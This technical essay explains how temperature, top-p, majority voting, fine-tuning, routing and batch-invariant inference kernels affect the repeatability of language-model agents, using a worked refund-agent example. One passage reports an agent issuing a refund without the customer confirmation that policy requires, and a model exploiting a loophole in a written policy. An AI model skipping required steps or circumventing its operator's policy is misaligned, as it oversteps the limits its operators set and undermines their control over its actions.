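# Low sampling temperature, task-specific fine-tuning and model routing as ways to make language-model agents predictable

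## What it means to make an agent predictable on a bounded job

A language model is a program that takes in some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Companies build these models into software that acts for them, for example by answering support tickets, changing flight bookings or sending refunds. Much of this work is bounded, meaning that the inputs fall within a known range, the software may take only a few actions, and someone can check the result. On a bounded job, the operator usually wants the same correct handling every time. Language models don't provide this by default, because they normally pick their words partly by chance. Operators try to get it by reducing this randomness, training the model further on the one job, or handing the open-ended parts of the work to a different model.

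### From next-word probabilities to an agent

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate sampling with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program uses a random number to pick a word according to these probabilities, so it picks "all" in about 44 of every 100 runs. It then adds "all" to the text, computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77, and draws again. The units it draws are tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match words, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy takes 27 tokens for 12 words.

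Each token the model samples becomes part of the input for the next, so if two runs of the same request differ by a single word, they continue from different texts after it. They often still reach the same conclusion, but nothing guarantees it.

Operators can set a number called the temperature, which controls how strongly each draw favors the more probable tokens. At temperature zero, the program skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The slides of the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture illustrate the two extremes with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues it with "the capital of France", and unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

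A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then justifies it, while a reasoning model tries a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line before settling on the beans. Reasoning can make an agent more predictable by giving the model a chance to drop a bad first guess. It can also make the agent less predictable, because the chain of thought may contain thousands of tokens and two runs can diverge at any of them.

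Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function, such as an order lookup, that the model can request. The surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, runs the function and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until it meets a stopping condition. *What is an agent?* separates read tools, which only observe, from write tools, which change something. The distinction matters for refunds because a mistaken write can send money to the wrong person, while an unnecessary lookup only wastes a fraction of a second.

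Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which adjusts its weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples, such as a shop's old tickets paired with the right decisions. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A program can supply the reward if it can check the output.

A router is the rule or model that decides which model handles a request. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes routers that send refund requests and technical questions down different paths, and others that send easy questions to a small, cheaper model and hard ones to a larger model. Anthropic says routing works well when the categories are distinct and the sorting is accurate. If a router mistakes a refund request for a technical question, the job has gone wrong before any specialised model receives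 the request.

### The refund agent

An online shop, for example, might use an agent to handle refund requests. The shop's policy is to grant refunds requested within 30 days of delivery, refuse later requests unless the item is faulty, and send anything above $100 to a member of staff. The agent reads a ticket, picks the policy rule that applies, calls one tool (refund, refuse or hand over) and writes a reply to the customer. For a given ticket, the first three steps should never vary, but the wording of the reply can vary without harm as long as it reports the decision correctly.

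Researchers test agents on very similar work. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated shop with a database, a written policy and a second language model that plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The conversation can take any course and the agent can word its replies freely, but the replies must contain two particular sums of money, and the only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to a particular credit card. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a similar refund test, in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 and send a confirmation, and a separate grader scores the tone.

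Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflow" for those whose steps the programmer has fixed in code. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability. If the shop's code always runs the four steps in the same order, its system is closer to a workflow, though people commonly call both agents. Fixing the order is probably the easiest way to make the system more predictable, because the model then has fewer choices to make.

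### Four meanings of "predictable"

An operator who asks for a predictable refund agent may have any of four properties in mind. Repeatability means that the agent makes the same decision when it gets the same ticket again. Robustness means that it makes equivalent decisions on tickets that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. Accuracy means that its decisions agree with the shop's policy. Staying within permitted actions means that it does nothing the operator has ruled out, whatever the result.

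An agent can be repeatable without being correct. Suppose it counts the 30 days from the date of the order, when the policy counts from delivery. If a customer whose parcel took a week to arrive writes in on day 33 after ordering, the agent will wrongly refuse the request every time. Engineers call this a consistent error. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, similarly distinguishes a model that gets the same low score on every run from one whose scores vary between runs. Running the ticket again may help an agent whose answers vary, but it won't help one that uses the wrong date rule.

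Repeatability without robustness is harder to notice. The agent might grant "I'd like to return the kettle" on every run and refuse "please take the kettle back" on every run. An engineer who resends saved tickets would find nothing wrong, yet customers with identical claims would get different treatment. The model's input also changes when a database returns its fields in a new order or a supplier changes its date format.

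An agent can also reach the correct result in a forbidden way. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in their test could issue the right return without first getting the customer's confirmation. This breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database correct. An agent can also respect the $100 limit on every ticket and still refund the wrong item. Code can enforce some limits. For example, the refund tool can reject any sum above $100. Other rules depend on how the model interprets the case, and no simple check covers them. It also isn't always obvious what the rules permit. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the written policy. The grader marked this as a failure, but Anthropic considered it the better outcome for the customer. I suspect most shops would also treat it as a failure.

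Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a similar division, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering. They measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all separately from accuracy. They use "predictability" in the unusual sense that an agent's stated confidence matches its record, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. This would be valuable in a refund agent, which could pass its doubtful tickets to staff, but it wouldn't ensure that the agent made the same decision twice on the same ticket.

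Their measure of consistent outcomes gives an agent that always fails the same score as one that always succeeds. For each task, they take the success rate p over repeated runs and compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 in both of those cases and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. They also measure whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order, but suggest that practitioners leave this out for open-ended creative work. The shop would therefore use this second measure for the decision but not for the reply. They exclude safety from the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a high average.

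### Counting successes: pass@k and pass^k

An engineer who runs the same ticket several times can summarise the results with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, or with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed. The two are equal for a single attempt and diverge as k grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on what an agent can do and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

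The pass@k measure suits programming because programmers can generate several candidate programs, run the tests and keep one that passes. A refund agent can't work this way because the money leaves on the first attempt. The right measure for it is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues proposed for this kind of customer-service work.

The plain success rate is still needed to estimate how many mistakes an agent will make. If 10,000 tickets arrive in a month and the agent handles 99% of them correctly, the shop should expect about 100 mistakes however they are distributed. Pass^k adds information about the distribution. Imagine one agent that gets 90 of 100 test tickets right on every run and the other ten wrong on every run, and another that has a 90% chance of getting each ticket right on each run. Both are 90% accurate, but over ten attempts per ticket, pass^k is 90% for the first agent and about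 35% for the second. Staff can identify the tickets the first agent always gets wrong and stop giving it that kind. They can't do the same for the second agent, because it could fail on any ticket.

Estimating pass^k takes more than k runs. If an agent succeeds on eight of ten trials, Yao and colleagues' method divides the number of three-trial groups made up entirely of successes (56) by the number of possible three-trial groups (120), which gives a pass^3 of 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, and this shortcut tends to overestimate the agent's reliability. The simulated customer in *τ-bench* words things differently on each trial, so a low pass^k can reflect poor robustness as well as poor repeatability.

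### The methods and the evidence on them

Lowering the temperature makes each draw less random without changing the model. Task-specific fine-tuning changes the model so that its probabilities favour the right decisions on this job. Model routing divides the work, so the shop can use tight settings for the refund decision and let another model write the reply with more freedom.

Part of the case for these methods is mathematical. For any model that uses the standard rule for turning scores into probabilities, we can calculate exactly how a lower temperature changes the odds. But the calculation assumes exact arithmetic, and real servers round their numbers. It also can't show that the most probable token is the right one.

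An experimenter can test the assumption about arithmetic by sending the same prompt many times at temperature zero and counting the distinct answers. Since no random draw remains at that setting, any difference must have another cause. Rabanser and colleagues list rounding in parallel calculations and changes in server load among the possible causes. The test measures repeatability, not accuracy, because identical answers can all be wrong.

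To find out whether a method causes an improvement, researchers need controlled experiments that change the temperature or the training and hold everything else fixed. Even then, a gain on mathematics questions may not carry over to refund tickets. Chance can also mislead an experimenter who runs each version only once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. The scoring code reported three decimal places, but without repeat runs, no one could judge whether the lead was stable.

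Trials of whole agents come closest to the shop's situation, because a mistake in reading the ticket can carry through to the payment. They are also hard to interpret, because a failure may come from the model, the harness, the simulated customer or the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* after other researchers found errors in the other 24. Anthropic advises engineers to suspect the task first when an agent fails it on every one of many trials, but an agent that consistently makes the same error would produce the same result. Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature to zero wherever they could and kept the default settings for reasoning models, which don't offer that control, so their trials can't show what a different temperature would have done.

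The last source of evidence is the practice of providers and operators. A provider's documentation establishes which settings a customer can change, and engineers' accounts record what they found worth doing. Neither is a measurement, and providers have products to sell. But the documentation does establish whether the shop can use a method at all, which no experiment can. For example, several leading providers have removed the temperature setting from their newer models.

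## What the mathematics of sampling predicts

### The temperature formula

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T divides each score before that happens:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

zᵢ is the score of token i, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose the refund agent is about to name its decision and only three options matter: refund with a score of 2, refuse with 1 and hand over with 0. The last column shows how often the agent would take the top option at 20 such steps in a row.

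| Temperature | Refund | Refuse | Hand over | All 20 steps take the top option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 87% |

At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. A gap of 1 makes the higher option 2.7 times as likely as the lower one at temperature 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and 148 times at 0.2. If the gap is only 0.1, the higher option is only 1.6 times as likely at 0.2, so the agent would pick the lower one in about 38 of every 100 runs. A low temperature therefore has the most effect where one option already scores clearly higher, and leaves close calls fairly random.

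Lowering the temperature never changes the order in which the model ranks its options. If the model scores "refuse" above "refund" on a ticket that deserves a refund, each reduction in temperature makes the wrong refusal more likely.

The last column raises the single-step probability to the 20th power to cover 20 tokens, which is only about a sentence. Over 1,000 steps with these scores, the chance of never leaving the top path is about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.2 and 96% at 0.1. A setting low enough for a one-word decision may therefore be far too high for a long chain of thought. These figures are for identical text, though, and the shop only needs the same decision. A run can leave the top path by writing "we have approved" instead of "we've approved" without changing the decision.

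As the temperature approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 100%. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs switch to greedy decoding.

Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens instead of only making them less probable. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that temperature leaves every token with some chance of being chosen. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Because k is fixed, it keeps candidates that make no sense after "The capital of France is" and may discard good ones after "The story begins with". Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up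 to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95, so the group shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability.

Programs usually apply temperature before top-p, and the two settings reinforce each other. With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, top-p drops "hand over" from the example and leaves a 73% chance of a refund. At a temperature of 0.2, "refund" alone exceeds the 0.9 threshold, so the agent picks it every time, which neither setting would guarantee on its own.

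### Greedy decoding and the most probable answer

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The best continuation after A has a probability of 0.5, and the best one after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a text with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The best text starting with B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but greedy decoding doesn't compare the two because it has already chosen A. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a four-token example in which greedy search finds a sequence with a probability of 0.048, and swapping its second and third tokens would give a more probable one.

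Lowering the temperature partway has the same bias. At 0.5, the chance of starting with A rises from 60% to 69%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose the rest of A's probability is split among five continuations, each with probability 0.1 given A, and the rest of B's goes to a single continuation. Squaring the probability of each complete text and rescaling would then give B a 55% share. Low temperature favors a first token with many mediocre continuations because it sharpens only the next token's probabilities at each step.

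Beam search looks further by keeping several partial texts at each step and extending all of them, so with two partial texts it would find the 0.36 answer. But the most probable text isn't necessarily a good one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that when researchers searched exhaustively for the most probable output of translation models, they often got an empty sentence. The paper gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs and looks nothing like a typical one.

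The shop cares about the most probable decision, which can differ from the decisions in both the greedy text and the most probable text. Suppose that in the A and B example, the most probable continuation of A ends in a refusal and every other text ends in a refund. At temperature 1, the agent grants the refund in 70% of runs. With greedy decoding, it refuses every time. This can happen whenever the model writes out its reasoning before its decision, but not when it states the decision in the first token, because greedy decoding then picks the most probable decision.

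### What the operator gains and loses

If the model's probabilities are accurate, an agent is right more often when it always takes the most probable decision. Suppose a refund is right in 66.5% of cases like the one in the table. An agent that always grants it is then right 66.5% of the time. An agent that samples at temperature 1 is right only when its draw matches the correct decision, which happens 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or 51%, of the time. Aboulalaâ defends sampling by arguing that a continuation that is correct in 45% of contexts should appear about 45% of the time. That is reasonable for prose, where variety helps make the text realistic, but it is a poor rule for tickets, because each has one right decision.

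But the argument depends on accurate probabilities, and the model will probably prefer the wrong decision on some types of ticket. As an invented example, suppose the shop gets 100 types of ticket in equal numbers. On 80 of them, an agent that samples is right 90% of the time. On the other 20, it is right 30% of the time and its most probable result is wrong.

Sampling gives a mean accuracy of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If the agent switches to always giving its most probable result, it gets the 80 types right every time and the 20 types wrong every time, for an accuracy of 80%. Per 100 tickets, the switch removes the 8 errors that sampling made on the easier types and adds 6 on the harder ones, which sampling got right 30% of the time.

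The repeated-trial measures change much more. The chance that all eight attempts at a ticket succeed, pass^8, rises from 34% for the sampling agent (0.8 × 0.9⁸ + 0.2 × 0.3⁸) to 80% after the switch. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, pass@8, falls from 99% to 80%, because a deterministic agent repeats the same result every time. An operator could therefore see a large improvement or a serious loss, depending on which measure they report, even though the number of mistakes has barely changed.

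With the same success rates, switching from sampling to the deterministic agent reduces mistakes only if the model's most likely answer is wrong for fewer than 25 types in 100. At 25, the two methods are equally accurate. At 30, sampling is right 72% of the time and the deterministic agent 70%.

The switch also changes which customers get wrong decisions. Under sampling, a customer with one of the 20 difficult types has a 30% chance of a correct decision, and another 30% chance if they write again and the agent starts afresh. After the switch, every such customer gets the wrong decision however often they resend the same request. But staff now need to test each type only once to find the 20, so a deterministic agent is much more useful to a shop that tests it and acts on the results than to one that doesn't.

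A moderate temperature can give higher accuracy than either extreme. If a single draw between two options decides each ticket, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the success rate on the easier types from 90% to 98.8% and cuts it on the harder types from 30% to 15.5%. Mean accuracy is then 82%, with a pass^8 of 73%. Accuracy is higher here than at either extreme because the easier types have made most of their possible gain while the harder types still sometimes succeed. This result depends on the invented figures, so it isn't a reason to choose 0.5 in practice.

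### Majority voting

Another way to approach the most probable decision is to sample several times and take the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for questions that a model answers by writing out its reasoning. The method samples several complete outputs and counts only their final answers. In one of the paper's examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model is asked how far apart the stops were. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled outputs reached the correct answer, 25, by different reasoning.

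Voting avoids the problem with A and B because it counts together all the texts that lead to the same decision. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote among 40 samples. This gap is strong evidence that greedy decoding can miss a model's most common answer, though PaLM is now an old model and made frequent errors.

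Voting works only if a program can match and count the answers. It would suit the shop's choice among refund, refuse and hand over, but not the wording of the reply. The agent would also have to hold the vote before calling the refund tool, or it might pay the customer several times.

With enough votes, the result is the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. The table applies this to the 100 ticket types, assuming that all wrong runs on a given type give the same answer.

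| Votes per ticket | Accuracy on the 80 types | Accuracy on the 20 types | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 81.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Mean accuracy peaks at five votes and then declines, because by then accuracy on the easier types can barely improve. An agent that takes five votes is slightly more accurate than the deterministic agent but, with a pass^8 of 75%, slightly less consistent.

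Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that if a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong but it sometimes produces the right one, more samples drive the accuracy of the vote towards zero and pass@k towards one. They also measured the gap between the two using a small Llama model's 256 stored answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems, but voting raised accuracy from about 27% with a single sample to 45% with about 64 samples, where it levelled off.

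A right answer can win the vote without a majority. In Bay and Yearick's data, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. The wrong answers were often scattered, which let a right answer win with, say, a third of the samples. The simpler theory in *Odds Law* (2026) covers decisions with two possible answers. In that case the vote converges on whichever answer the model gives more than half the time, even if that answer is wrong, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. A refund decision with three options is closer to the two-answer case because errors have little room to scatter.

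The number of votes needed depends on how far the most common answer leads the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that the vote returns the most common answer, 1 − (M − 1)exp(−Kγ²/2), where K is the number of samples, γ is the lead and M is the number of possible answers. If an agent splits 90 to 10 between two decisions, the lead is 0.8 and ten samples guarantee a probability of about 96%. If it splits 55 to 45, the lead is 0.1 and it takes about 600 samples to guarantee 95%. The bound is conservative, so fewer samples would do, but near-ties still take many samples to settle by voting, and they are also hard to settle by lowering the temperature.

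The lead also isn't known in advance. *BARS* (2026) describes a procedure that samples until it can certify the most common answer, or refuses to answer if it runs out of budget. Certified answers take 100 to 1,000 times as many samples as ordinary budgeted ones. The shop could send refused tickets to staff, but this kind of certificate can't reveal that the model is consistently wrong.

Reasoning makes agreement harder to interpret. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models wrong less often.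 The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The remaining errors are still a concern for operators because they look more like confident answers, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The cost of voting

Five votes use about five times as many output tokens as one. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, since most of the gain in accuracy comes early. The size of that gain depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 70.1% on GSM8K with one sample to 80.9% with 16, while average tokens per question rose from 297 to 4,749. A version with 7 billion parameters rose only from 90.1% to 93.4% with a similar increase in tokens.

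Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found even smaller gains with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 98% to 99.6% on mathematics problems with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. The weaker Flash-Lite model got slightly worse beyond 15 samples. Loo takes this as a sign that extra samples add noise, but the study used another model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting answers, so that method may have caused the decline. The study was also small, with 250 questions for Flash-Lite. Improving from 98% to 99.6% removes four in five errors, which might well be worth the money if each error is a wrongly paid refund.

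If the program can see the model's probabilities, it can use a method that needs less computation. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, read the probabilities at the token that settles the choice, instead of recording only which option the model drew. In their study, which used a language model to simulate shoppers, this gave sufficiently accurate estimates with about a twentieth of the computation. If the model reasons first, those probabilities depend on the reasoning, so the shop would still need to average over several runs. It would also need a provider that reveals the probabilities, and Welleck and colleagues note that fewer providers do.

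### What the calculations assume

The 20-step calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the three scores are the same at each one. In real text, the scores change with every token, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 87%, which mainly illustrates how small chances accumulate.

The figures for pass^8, pass@8 and voting also rely on a safer assumption, that repeated runs of the same ticket are independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions with the same model and found almost no correlation between runs beyond the difficulty of the problem. The assumption would not hold if the agent could see its earlier attempts, for example in a customer's ticket history.

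The example also assumes that each type of ticket is always worded the same way. A new wording changes the scores and sometimes their order, so even with greedy decoding, some of the shop's 100 ticket types would succeed in one wording and fail in another. The shop would then no longer have exactly 80 types that always work and 20 that never do.

Finally, the formula assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding on a real server can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

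## Repeated identical requests at temperature zero

### One prompt sent 1,000 times

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), by Horace He and colleagues, reports the best-known test of how much this rounding matters. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with the temperature at zero and reasoning off. With exact arithmetic, all 1,000 answers would have been the same, but the 1,000-token answers came in 80 different versions. The most common version appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

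All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72.

Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was harmless. The test also used a single prompt and a long, open-ended answer, which has far more places to diverge than a refund decision of one or two words.

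### Why the same request gets different scores

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the total of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up after each shuffle, and got 102 different totals.

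On a model server, the order in which numbers are added depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers group requests into batches and process each batch together on a GPU, a chip with many cores that work in parallel. Small programs called kernels carry out each operation on the GPU. When a batch is large, a kernel can keep every core busy by giving each sum to a single core. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and then add the partial totals. Grouping the same numbers differently can change the rounding.

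Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. The same refund ticket may therefore produce slightly different token scores at noon and at midnight. The top token usually doesn't change, but if two tokens nearly tie, the difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text can then change too.

The unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish does not normally explain why identical requests get different outputs, though many engineers used to think it did, including Willison (2025) by his own account. The order can affect kernels that use atomic adds, which let each core add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. But a language model normally uses no atomic adds when computing its next token. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

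The old explanation is right about rounding but wrong about what varies between runs. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same outputs. A customer sees different outputs because other customers' requests change the batches. Moving the model to CPUs wouldn't help, since CPU servers also batch requests. Engineers can make outputs repeatable without giving up parallel computation if they stop the batch size from affecting the order of addition.

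### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

*CoRun* (2026) defines batch invariance as a request getting the same output regardless of the other requests in its batch and its position among them. This is a stronger condition than getting the same output when the same batch runs twice.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. For matrix multiplication, the new kernel uses one configuration for every batch size, which reduces its speed by about 20%. Attention was harder, because a kernel often has to split a long list of earlier tokens to stay fast. In a standard kernel, the number of parts depends on the load, so 1,000 tokens might be split into four parts of 250 at one time and a different number of parts at another. The new kernel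 fixes the size of the parts instead. If the size is 256, for example, 1,000 tokens always make three parts of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, which is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation. In a separate speed test, one GPU running the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens in its default mode. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with a better attention kernel.

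An operator can now get the same property from vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as a beta in late 2026. One environment variable turns it on, and it runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option, which is off by default. Both are server settings, so a shop that sends its tickets to another company's server can't turn them on itself.

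Estimates of how much deterministic mode slows inference vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post announcing SGLang's deterministic mode, reported a slowdown of about 34%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured much larger slowdowns on models spread across four GPUs. *BlockLock* (2026) tested vLLM's deterministic mode on two smaller models.

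| Measured by | Deterministic mode | Models | Time compared with default mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Its own version of vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| LMSYS | SGLang | SGLang's own test | 1.34 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, one GPU | 1.39 to 1.49 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B, four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
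| Xin and colleagues | vLLM | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B, four GPUs | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | More than 2 times |

The highest figures come from heavy loads, under which the deterministic server's queue kept growing. The people who measured these slowdowns also had an interest in the result. LMSYS was announcing a mode it wanted people to use, while *Detent* and *BlockLock* present faster alternatives to the existing modes. For a small model on one GPU at a moderate load, a slowdown of about 1.3 to 2 times seems a fair estimate.

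*LLM-42* (2026) found that when only one request in a batch needs determinism, the whole batch still has to run on the slower deterministic kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in its test. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

The slowdown from making outputs repeatable may shrink soon. The system in *Detent* keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which of them the server picks, and it runs only 4% to 17% slower than the default. *BlockLock* instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, which adds 5% to 7% to the running time.

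According to Xin and colleagues, the guarantee also holds only within one deployment, meaning the same model, software, GPU type, number of GPUs and settings. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the Thinking Machines kernels give different results on different GPU designs. A company that switches to a different GPU design should therefore expect some outputs to change, even in deterministic mode.

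### Numerical precision and reasoning models

Keeping more digits also makes swaps rarer. Servers commonly use the 16-bit format BF16, which stores only 7 binary digits after the leading one, or between two and three decimal digits in all. The 32-bit format FP32 stores 23, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. The order of addition still affects the result, but it can swap two tokens only if they are much closer to a tie than with BF16.

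Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, published at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which reason before they answer. They ran each model with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The experiment therefore covers changes in both hardware and load, which matters to a customer whose provider spreads requests over different machines.

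On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16. The standard deviation was 4.6 points for the other reasoning model and below 2 for the two non-reasoning models. In FP32 it was practically zero for all four.

The 9-point figure overstates the variation for a large workload, because each of the 30 problems is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for every model. Individual answers still changed, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

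Output length varied much more than accuracy. On AIME, the number of tokens a reasoning model wrote for a given problem had an average standard deviation of over 9,000, compared with 100 to 200 for the other models. Yuan and colleagues traced the differences between runs to near-ties in the probabilities of candidate tokens. In one example, the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A long chain of thought contains many such near-ties. On the 500 problems, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32.

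FP32 needs twice the memory and time of BF16. The paper therefore proposes LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes this paper as an example of the explanation based on parallel cores, but the measurements don't depend on that explanation because the experiment varied batch size and hardware directly.

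### Different texts and different decisions

The Feynman test counts any changed character as a difference, whereas the shop cares only about the decision. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, had already measured changes in the text and changes in the answer separately. They gave five models multiple-choice questions from eight tasks, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of the questions but wrote the same text on only 36.8%. On accounting questions, the figures were 66.7% and 4.6%. Accuracy on some tasks differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and the worst of the ten runs.

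They also counted how many questions a model got right at least once and how many it got right every time, which correspond to pass@10 and pass^10. On college mathematics, GPT-4o got 88% of the questions right at least once and 44% right every time.

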